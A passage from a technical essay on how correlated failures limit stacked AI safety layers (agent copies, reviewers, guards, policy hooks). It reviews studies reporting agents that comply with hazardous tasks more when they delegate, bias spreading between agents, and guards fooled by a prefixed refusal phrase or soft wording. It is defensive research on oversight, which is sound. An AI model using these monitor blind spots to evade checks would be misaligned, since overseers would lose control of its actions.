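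Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), reach a similar conclusion about financial firms in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model a fleet of agents built on one foundation model and prove that part of the risk remains however large the fleet grows. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, because later monitoring and detection cannot remove that part of the risk. The result follows from assuming a shared exposure, and their numbers are illustrative, so the paper does not show how much risk would remain for any existing model.

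The software that collects the agents' answers, called the voter, can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues include it as a separate component in their model, and adding agents cannot reduce the system's failure rate below the voter's own. If a bug in the company's approval software lets through one command in a thousand regardless of what the agents decide, the system will miss at least one prohibited command in a thousand.

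### Two different kinds of layer

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population, which suits copies of one model given the same instructions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, since an input that trips up people working in one way may be easy for people working in another. The same extension covers two different kinds of layer, A and B. On a given request x they both miss with probability θA(x)·θB(x), and averaging over requests gives

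joint miss = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if requests that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two layers fail together less often than independent layers would.

To see how much this matters, keep the model with easy and hard requests as layer A. Let layer B have the same miss probabilities, 0.01 on 90% of requests and 0.9 on 10%, but let its hard requests be different ones. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.98% in every case, while the actual rate depends on the overlap:

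| Share of all prohibited requests that are hard for both layers | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 8.1% |
| 5% | 4.1% |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.98% |
| 0% | 0.19% |

Negative covariance does occur. Bishop describes a pair of faults in two reactor-protection programs that affected similar functions. One fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never be wrong at the same time. Littlewood and colleagues mention another case, from an experiment in which researchers deliberately planted errors in programs, but they call it contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real system. The programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment had positive covariance.

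Mixing has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. The product θA(x)·θB(x) never exceeds the average of θA(x)² and θB(x)², so a mixed pair misses no more than the average of a pair of As and a pair of Bs. If those two pairs are equally reliable, replacing one A with a B cannot make the pair less reliable. Littlewood and Miller also showed that, for systems in which one working version is enough, it is best, other things being equal, to use every available method and spread the versions as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, two of A, two of B and one of C is better than three of A and one each of B and C.

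A layer that is much worse than the model on its own can still add more than another copy. Suppose that a policy hook stops only 30% of prohibited requests, and that its chance of stopping a request doesn't depend on how hard the request is for the model. The hook and one copy of the model together miss 0.099 × 0.7 = 6.9% of prohibited requests, compared with 8.1% for two copies. The hook would only have to stop about 18% to match the second copy. If it stopped less than that, the second copy would add more. Littlewood and colleagues give the same warning about a method that is very different but unreliable.

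The worker and the reviewer in the invented company fall between these cases. They run on one model but have different instructions, and the reviewer also sees the command that the worker proposes, so each has its own difficulty function and mathematically they are an A and a B. Whether their hard requests overlap almost completely or only moderately has to be measured. In Yang's tests, two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their misses were independent, multiplying the two rates would give 1.1%. A set of fixed rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% that multiplying their rates gives.

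### How the agents' answers combine

Everything so far assumes that a single refusal is enough to stop the action. Other arrangements are common, and some of them reverse the effect of correlation. With three copies of the model that has easy and hard requests, a harmful action goes ahead at these rates:

| The action goes ahead if | Three copies | If they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| All three miss | 7.3% | 0.10% |
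| At least two miss | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| Any one misses | 12.7% | 26.9% |

The last row describes a company that has several worker agents and lets an employee take a refused request to the next one. The action goes ahead as soon as one agent complies. If a copy misses x with probability θ(x), all n copies refuse with probability (1 − θ(x))ⁿ, so the rate at which the employee succeeds is

1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ]

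If an employee can ask ten copies of the model and needs only one to comply, 18.6% of prohibited requests get through, compared with 64.7% for ten independent agents with the same average miss rate. Correlation helps here because copies of one model agree with each other more often than independent agents do. They all miss the hard requests and all refuse the easy ones. The same agreement hurts when one refusal is enough to block a request.

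This isn't a reason to allow retries, because the rate of 18.6% is still nearly twice that of a single agent and rises with more attempts. The 1% chance of compliance on an easy request adds up, so after 100 attempts the employee would succeed on about 67% of prohibited requests. If the company recorded each refusal and applied it to every agent, the rate would stay at 9.9% for anyone who resends the same request unchanged. To lower the rate to 3.5%, the company would have to put each request to all ten agents before acting and stop if any refused.

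False refusals follow the same arithmetic as retries, since one mistaken refusal is enough to block a harmless request. Layers that tend to make the same mistakes therefore block fewer harmless requests than layers that make different ones. A stack of very different layers does better against harmful requests but may annoy its users more.

Majority voting, the rule that Eckhardt and Lee studied, barely reduces misses in this example. A single copy misses 9.9%, three copies miss 9.7%, and five miss 9.9%. With more copies, the rate approaches 10%, because each copy is more likely to miss a hard request than to refuse it, so adding votes makes a miss more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that inputs on which more than half of the versions fail limit how much voting can help. In one of their hypothetical cases, the system performed best with seven versions and got worse with more.

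Voting works better when no input is that difficult, though still less well than it would if versions failed independently. In another of their examples, no more than a tenth of versions failed on any one input, and a single version failed once in 5,000 inputs on average. The system needed 17 versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs, whereas five would have been enough under independence.

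Anchan and Sen give an upper limit on the floor for a large vote that can be calculated from only the average failure rate and the correlation between pairs. With a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the floor could be anywhere from zero to 3.1%. Even choosing different kinds of layer doesn't reliably improve the vote under this rule. Littlewood and colleagues note that three different methods with equal failure rates can produce a worse vote than three versions made by one method.

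### What makes copies agree on a single request

Step 2 of the derivation squares θ(x), which is correct only if the copies make independent random choices about the request. Several common features of agent systems can violate this condition, and the joint miss rate is then usually higher than E[θ²].

The most direct influence is the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable next word or word fragment, so two copies that receive the same text should give the same answer. Every θ(x) becomes either 0 or 1, φ becomes 1, and another copy adds nothing. In the example, if each copy always gave its currently more common answer, any number of copies would miss exactly the hard 10%. An employee would gain nothing by sending a refused request again.

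Identical requests at temperature zero can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives slightly different totals, which can change the model's next word. This variation is poor protection because nobody designed it to make copies disagree and an operator may remove it at any time. Some models do not let developers set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature value a developer sends.

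Copies can also repeat each other at higher temperatures if they share a random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, that makes a model's output repeatable for a given seed but runs about a third slower on average. A company may well want this mode so that it can reproduce an agent's exact behaviour after an incident. It should then give each copy its own seed, because copies with the same seed and input would make the same choices.

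Shared instructions or context can also make two copies more likely to miss the same request. Suppose that on a particular request, a copy misses with probability 0.2 under half of the possible wordings of its instructions and 0.8 under the other half. Averaged over wordings, it misses half the time. Two copies with independently worded instructions would both miss with probability 0.5², or 25%. Two copies with the same wording would both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 34%. The 9-point difference is Eckhardt and Lee's variance term again, arising from the instructions instead of the requests. A misleading document that both copies read, or an employee's plausible explanation passed along with the request, would have the same kind of effect.

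One way to handle this is to count everything the copies share as part of the request x. Deleting a log under one set of instructions is then a different x from deleting the same log under another set, so the formula holds again. But a measured θ(x) applies only to the instructions and context used in the test.

Giving the reviewer a fresh context should help, because the reviewer then doesn't inherit the worker's reasoning. Anchan and Sen suggest that a check made in a fresh context depends less on the original error than one made by a model continuing its own work. They consider this plausible but not established, and support it with research in which models that reconsidered the same evidence in the same context tended to repeat their mistakes.

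Agents that read each other's verdicts no longer judge requests separately. If the reviewer sees that the worker has accepted a request, it may take this as a sign that the request is acceptable. Suppose that seeing the acceptance raises the reviewer's miss probability from 0.01 to 0.2 on easy requests and from 0.9 to 0.95 on hard ones. The overall joint miss rate rises only from 8.1% to 8.7%. But joint misses become 20 times as common on easy requests, where a second copy had helped most, rising from one in 10,000 to one in 500.

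Discussion between agents may not correct this. Anchan and Sen cite theoretical work in which agents with correlated errors converge on shared mistakes when they debate. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents that defer to their peers increase the part of the risk that adding more agents cannot remove. If agents defer more when the system is under stress, they can fail together even if they had no shared fault to begin with. A company that wants its agents to confer can have each one record a verdict before seeing the others' verdicts, and treat any refusal at that stage as final.

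## Testing whether agents on the same or similar models fail together

To test whether copies of a model fail together, researchers would ideally give several agents on one model the same prohibited requests, keep the agents apart, and count how often they all fail to refuse. Few such counts exist, and most of the evidence comes from related experiments, in which researchers sampled one model many times, watched teams of agents work together, or compared different models' answers to exam questions.

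### One model, the same request, many samples

Repeated sampling comes closest to the ideal test, because two separate samples from a model behave like two copies with the same instructions. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

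Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 answers on 18% to 28% of requests. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowers the average to 17.8% of requests, and counting it as refusal lowers it to 11.4%. Either way, the 20 answers were all refusals or all compliant on more than 80% of requests on average.

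The chance of a miss clusters near zero because the models refused most requests every time. There is much less sign of a second cluster near one. Larsen describes the remaining requests as a smaller, variable group. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 answers was full compliance. About 400 of those also had at least one refusal or partial compliance, leaving about 55 (1.6% of all combinations) with full compliance every time.

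The published averages also limit how often two answers to the same request could have disagreed, so they give a range for what a second copy would have added:

| | Partial compliance counts as a miss | Only full compliance counts |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate of one copy | 17% | 6% |
| Share of those misses that a second copy would stop | 12–16% | 23–32% |
| The same share if misses were independent | 81% | 92% |
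| Miss correlation φ | 0.80–0.86 | 0.65–0.75 |

These correlations are close to the 0.80 of the invented model with easy and hard requests. Under the looser definition of a miss, about 1.6% of requests would have been missed by all 20 copies, compared with 6% by one copy. Extra copies would have helped these models, but far less than if the copies' misses were independent.

The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because Haiku sometimes gave different labels to identical answers, which makes copies look less alike than they are. The figures also mix temperatures. At temperature zero, labels changed on 5% to 12% of requests, and at temperature 1 they changed on 13% to 24%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) similarly reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed across separate runs at temperature zero.

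Correlation also depends on which requests the testers choose. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable in Larsen's data, with a compliance rate of 45.9%, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same label. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. A company rule against deleting firewall logs might fall into this group, since a model's general safety training may never have covered it. None of the requests were disguised the way an attacker might disguise them, and every copy might well fail to recognize a well-disguised request as harmful.

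Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning explains some of the variation in whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generating five pieces of reasoning for each request and five answers from each piece. The models refused some requests every time. On others, they refused after some pieces of reasoning and complied after others, but answers that followed the same reasoning nearly always agreed.

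In one of the models, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether it refused. The model complied almost fully across 15 runs when its reasoning began by trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft, but refused in all 15 runs when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do this. The same two sentences had much the same effect on a second model, whose developer had trained it on the output of the same larger model.

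These results further support giving the reviewer a fresh context. The result for the second model also suggests that models with different names can share a weakness if they were trained from the same teacher model.

### Two agents on one harmful task

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on larger models. They wrote 49 hazardous tasks, such as building a tool to find personal data in a database. They gave each task first to a single agent and then to a principal, an agent that could pass work to a subordinate running on the same model. Either agent could refuse. In a third version, the subordinate also had simulated tools.

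In the table, the figure for independence is the square of the single agent's rate. Perfect correlation would leave that rate unchanged.

| Model | One agent complies fully | The pair, if independent | The pair, measured | Harmful tool calls by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.5% | 6.0% | 20.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 6.0% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
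| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 5.0% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 2.0% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 9.4% | 77.6% | 65.3% |

For four of the six models, the pair did worse than it would have if the two agents' failures had been perfectly correlated. Correlation cannot explain this, so pairing the agents must have changed how they behaved or what the test counted. DeepSeek refused 40.8% of the tasks when working alone but only 10.2% as a principal that could delegate to a subordinate. The subordinate saw only the principal's instruction, which might omit the signs of harm in the original request. The instructions given to the principal also pressured it to finish the task. Without that pressure, the DeepSeek pair's failure rate fell to 46.9%, still well above the single agent's.

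The measured column may overstate harm because it counts a task as fully executed whenever the subordinate does everything the principal asked, even if the request was harmless. Ying and colleagues judged that GPT-5 passed harmful intent to the subordinate in only 2% of tasks, so some of the 36.7% counted as fully executed may have been harmless. GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek still did clearly worse as pairs than as single agents in the tool-call column, which doesn't have this problem.

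Claude's 4.1% isn't evidence of independence, even though it almost exactly matches the product of the miss rates. Claude refused 71.4% of tasks as a principal, up from 59.2% alone, so those miss rates no longer applied. The 4.1% is also only two of 49 tasks.

A reviewer that reads the employee's original request is in a better position than these subordinates. But the experiment shows that a company cannot assume an agent's miss rate, measured alone, will stay the same when it works with another agent.

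### Shared errors and spreading errors

Agents running on the same model can make the same mistake because they all started with it, or because one made it and the others adopted it. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, treat these as separate failures. The first, monoculture collapse, comes from how the system is specified, above all from using the same or similar models throughout. The second, conformity bias, comes from how the agents interact.

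Reid and colleagues illustrate monoculture collapse with an invented fraud-detection system of five agents, each a variant of one model. Fraudsters find wording that the model misclassifies, and all five agents approve the transactions with high confidence. More agents would only add to the apparent consensus. To test for this, they suggest giving every agent the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud, and checking whether the agents all approve the same fraudulent ones. To test for conformity, they suggest showing an agent made-up answers attributed to its peers and measuring how far its own answers shift.

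Together, the two tests separate joint misses that agents share from the start from those that spread between them. Misses of the first kind appear even among agents that have not communicated. Any additional joint misses after the agents confer have spread between them, and keeping agents apart prevents only these.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* says monoculture collapse among agents was largely a theoretical concern in mid-2025, but that evidence has started to arrive since. Its main evidence is a comparison of exam answers from different models, not from agents that share one model.

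*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running on one model. In the coding experiment, one agent wrote programs for 280 security-related tasks. Four reviewers, instructed to look at security, correctness, efficiency and readability, scored each program from 1 to 5 for readiness to deploy. The writer revised its code in response over five rounds. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds and used a separate program, CodeQL, to find vulnerabilities.

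The teams reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But Ganesh and colleagues also looked separately at programs with an average score of at least 3, in which any remaining vulnerability had got past the whole team. Several types persisted in this group or became more common from round to round. Flaws that let an attacker redirect a site's users to another address became more common with several different models, as did flaws that let an attacker insert false entries in a log.

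The coding results probably combine the two kinds of failure. The same flaws appeared with different models, which suggests that the agents shared a blind spot from the start. The reviewers' scores also moved closer together and towards approval over the rounds, which suggests conformity. Because the code also changed between rounds, the experiment can't show how much each kind of failure contributed.

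Their hiring experiment isolates spreading more clearly. Four agents scored how well 8,000 synthetic résumés fitted job descriptions. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one agent to favour or penalise candidates according to ethnic or gender stereotypes. The other agents soon showed the same bias, although their instructions had not changed. The bias continued after the researchers removed the biased instructions.

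Teams that mixed different models still amplified certain code vulnerabilities and still picked up the biased agent's preferences. Rerunning a team with new random seeds changed individual scores and programs, but the same failures recurred. These experiments measured code flaws and biased scores, not how often same-model agents fail to refuse together.

### Different models that give the same wrong answers

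A company that wants less overlap might run its reviewer on another vendor's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

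Sharing a developer explained only a little of this. After allowing for accuracy, it raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and about 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

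Raw agreement between models can mislead because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called CAPA that adjusts for chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 0.33% of the time, so chance agreement is 81.33%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.9 − 0.8133) / (1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near tie.

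Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's answers correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version.

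As with the programs from different vendors' coding agents, changing vendors therefore doesn't guarantee different blind spots. Yang's tests of judges on agent actions also suggest this. Every pair of judges Yang compared came from different vendors, yet some pairs missed many of the same actions.

### Why agreement on wrong answers is not joint failure

Kim and colleagues' 60% figure measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't mean that a second model misses 60% of what the first one misses. The calculation for a stack requires the rate at which both models are wrong, whether or not they choose the same wrong option.

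The two numbers can move in opposite directions. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If they fail on the same questions but always choose different wrong options, their agreement is 0% and their joint failure rate is 10%. If they fail independently but always choose the same wrong option when both fail, their agreement is 100% and their joint failure rate is 1%. The second pair looks worse by the measure in Kim and colleagues' study but would make a far better stack.

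*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors hurt the majority vote, which scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so a system that could recognise the correct answer whenever at least one model gave it would have scored 98.4%.

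A refusal decision has only one wrong option, which is to let a prohibited action through. Two layers that both miss the action have therefore made the same error, so agreement on errors is always 100% and a company learns nothing from it. CAPA is easier to apply to refusals. When the only outcomes are a catch or a miss and the layers have equal miss rates, CAPA equals φ. But the values that Goel and colleagues published are for exam questions, so anyone who wants φ for refusals has to collect data on refusals.

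Developers also want their models to refuse different things, whereas an exam has the same answer key for every model. *RefusalBench* (2026) found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9% across models on the same set of biology research prompts. Such differences don't guarantee that a second model adds useful coverage. Three of the models refused more than half of the prompts that the test's designers wrote as legitimate research requests, so pairing one of them with a more permissive model would block much harmless work.

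### Refusing in chat and refusing to act

Most refusal tests measure what a model writes, but the company needs to know what its agents do. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared the two on 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in matched versions: a plain chat message, one with tools available, and one with tools and more pressing or manipulative wording. They then checked each tool call against 20 fixed rules that flag actions such as requesting protected patient data or skipping a required approval.

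Each of the five models received 384 harmful requests in all three versions. The last column below follows from the rates that Gupta and colleagues published for the ordinary tool version:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
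| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call once tools were available. Random variation between runs probably explains only a small part of this. In Larsen's data, models that had just refused a request complied, even partially, only about 3% of the time when they answered it again. The tool rules also produced few false alarms, flagging 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

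A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on the requests it had refused more than twice as often as Llama did. Command R7B made few unsafe calls, but much of its apparent safety came from not using tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

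Safety reminders in the instructions reduced unsafe calls in every model. On requests refused in chat, they cut the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented most unsafe calls in Gemma and a minority in the other four models, usually by stopping the model from calling any tool.

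*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in the same direction for models that work with images. On three safety benchmarks, every leading model tested refused less reliably when it could use tools such as zooming, and failures to refuse rose by up to 68.7% in relative terms.

A model may also refuse a chat request for reasons unrelated to safety. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite only a lack of the necessary tools. The second kind disappears once a developer supplies the tools. Such refusals probably did not affect Gupta and colleagues' results much, because their chat versions did not mention tools and their models refused at most 1% of a sample of harmless chat requests.

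The table is more encouraging for layered systems. If a model's chat response and its tool call are treated as two layers, their miss correlation is between about 0.06 and 0.24, well below the estimates for repeated samples of one prompt. Of the requests that led Qwen to make an unsafe call, it had refused 72% in chat. For the other four models, the share ranges from 35% to 60%. A copy of the same model that reads the request as a plain question, before the worker uses any tools, might therefore catch much of what the worker misses. The true gain could be smaller, because the chat versions were worded differently and a real reviewer would see the request as the employee wrote it.

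A low miss rate or a low correlation in chat cannot replace a test of the action itself. To test the worker in the running example, the company should connect it to a disposable copy of a machine, send it prohibited requests, and check afterwards whether the firewall logs are still there. It should count a miss if the worker refuses but then deletes the logs, or if it sets their retention period to zero days without running a delete command. The company should test the reviewer the same way, giving it the request and the proposed command in the form it will receive in deployment.

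## Choosing monitors and policy hooks that catch what the model misses

A new layer is useful if it stops requests that the agent accepts. A company choosing a monitor or a policy hook can start by listing what the check would share with the agent, since anything they share can make both miss the same case:

| Shared element | How it could let the firewall logs disappear |
|---|---|
| Model | The worker and the check both take the deletion for housekeeping |
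| Training data | Two different models both learned from examples in which polite requests were harmless |
| Policy text | The policy forbids deleting logs but doesn't mention retention periods |
| View of the input | Both read the employee's misleading explanation, or neither sees what a script will do |
| Host software | The worker uses a tool that bypasses the software running the check |
| Behaviour on error or timeout | An overloaded server delays the check, and the command runs without it |

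If a policy hook sends each action to the agent's own model for review, the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent. The hook still runs in separate software, so the agent cannot skip it, and the company can give the reviewer a fresh context and stricter instructions.

A monitor that uses a different model may still miss the same failures if both models learned from similar data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guards, which are models that classify text as harmful or harmless. The dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so a guard trained on it could learn that refusal language means safety. To test this, the researchers put a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request" in front of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such phrases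 changed the verdict of WildGuard, a guard trained on this data, from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful responses. Three neutral sentences did so on 0.7%.

Two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, close to their rates for the neutral sentences. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data, also had the weakness to some degree. The guards differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training data caused the weakness. A buyer who cannot inspect the training data can still run this kind of test.

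### Monitors and the requests that a model answers

Developers usually judge a monitor by its recall, the share of harmful requests in a test set that it flags. Recall gives full credit for flagging requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures recall separately on the harmful requests that the model answers.

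Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The indirect version might ask how a character in a story could do something, while the blunt version states the harm and the intention. The same model and a second one checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Google's Gemma 4 31B responded to each version eight times, and Karne counted it as complying if at least one of the eight responses did. Gemma complied with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

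Karne checked whether indirect requests were simply milder ones that deserved an answer. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, two automated graders judged the answers against the original request. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

Karne tested seven monitors on the same requests, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. Four are guards that read only the text of the request. The other three, two probes and a method called Latent Guard, read Gemma's internal activity. All seven flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, so they were weakest on the wording that Gemma answered most. The table covers the indirect versions. Its last column, calculated from Karne's rates, treats Gemma and the monitor as two layers and gives the correlation between their misses:

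| Monitor | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered | φ with Gemma's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 0.49 |

The three monitors that read Gemma's own activity overlapped most with its refusals. An internal signal of harm in Gemma was weaker on softened requests, so a monitor that relies on this signal will tend to miss the requests that Gemma accepts. The attention probe flagged more of the refused requests than any other monitor, but it flagged less than half as many of the answered ones as gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy before deciding. On the direct versions, even gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 78% of the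 requests Gemma refused but only 39% of those Gemma answered.

Karne also tested whether blunt wording affects a guard's verdict. He averaged the difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of requests to get a direction that represents bluntness. Adding this direction to the guard's activity on indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. A direction calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%. This suggests that Qwen3Guard's verdicts depend partly on bluntness rather than harm, though the experiment covers only one guard.

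The invented employee also words the request softly, asking to clear out old logs rather than to destroy evidence that investigators need. The company learns little if a monitor flags the blunt version, since the worker agent would probably refuse that version itself. The company would learn more by collecting prohibited requests that the agent accepts and measuring the monitor's recall on those.

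### Pairing monitors and retraining them

In Karne's study, adding a second monitor gained little over making the first one more sensitive. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. When it ran alongside WildGuard and either could flag a request, 108 got through, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. If gpt-oss-safeguard alone had been set to flag the same share of harmless prompts, it would have let through 116.

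Karne also limited each pair to a total of 1% false flags, so both monitors had to be stricter about what they flagged. Under this limit, when a flag from either monitor was enough, no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair let through 163 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Overlap between the monitors' misses explains only part of this, because the pair would still have let through 149 if its monitors had missed independently. The limit on false flags had already removed most of the possible gain. Averaging the two monitors' scores reduced this pair's misses to 133, but none of the other 20 pairs beat the best single monitor this way.

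Retraining did much more. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197, again allowing it to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column of the table covers 250 harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process:

| Qwen3Guard's extra training | Flagged, of indirect requests Gemma answered | Flagged, of harmless indirect requests | Flagged, of harmless questions with alarming words |
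|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as originally worded | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only the harmful requests came in indirect versions, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels mostly fixed this and kept recall at 89%. The remaining problem is false refusals on alarming words, which can be much more common with another guard. After the same training, Llama Guard 3 flagged 91% of the answered requests, up from 5%, but it also flagged 30% of the harmless questions with alarming words.

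Karne tried a common remedy for false refusals, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the guard's training on originally worded requests. Recall on the answered requests fell to 4%. Many of the harmless prompts were worded indirectly, so the guard seems to have learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

A company could apply the same method to its own policy by writing both prohibited and permitted requests about logs in each of several styles. Karne's evidence comes from single English requests in chat, so the company would still have to test the result on its agents' actions.

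### Rules and judges checking the same actions

Checks on proposed actions run later than request monitors and see different information. Yang compared fixed rules with language-model judges on 1,119 actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings. Of these, 560 were labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". The rules were 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a program that checks agents' actions before they run. The main judges were three Claude models and GPT-5.5. They saw each action without its human-written description, which often revealed the danger.

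The table counts misses among the 560 actions that should have been blocked. A request for human review counts as a catch, as in the results given earlier from this study.

| Judge | Missed alone | Still missed after adding Haiku | After adding Opus | After adding Sonnet | After adding the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 59 | – | 29 | 43 | 9 |
| Claude Opus | 59 | 29 | – | 49 | 7 |
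| Claude Sonnet | 95 | 43 | 49 | – | 10 |

Haiku and Opus both missed 29 actions, compared with about 6 expected if their misses were independent. The rules and Opus both missed 7, compared with about 8 expected. The rules alone missed 75 actions, more than Haiku or Opus, but they stopped 52 of the 59 that Opus missed. Sonnet stopped only 10 of those 59.

Judges from other vendors were no more independent. Yang ran a DeepSeek model on 431 of the 560 actions, and its misses correlated with those of the four main judges at 0.27 to 0.44, but with those of the rules at only 0.06. GPT-5.5's misses seemed to overlap less with the Claude models', but part of that difference came from how often GPT-5.5 asked for human review.

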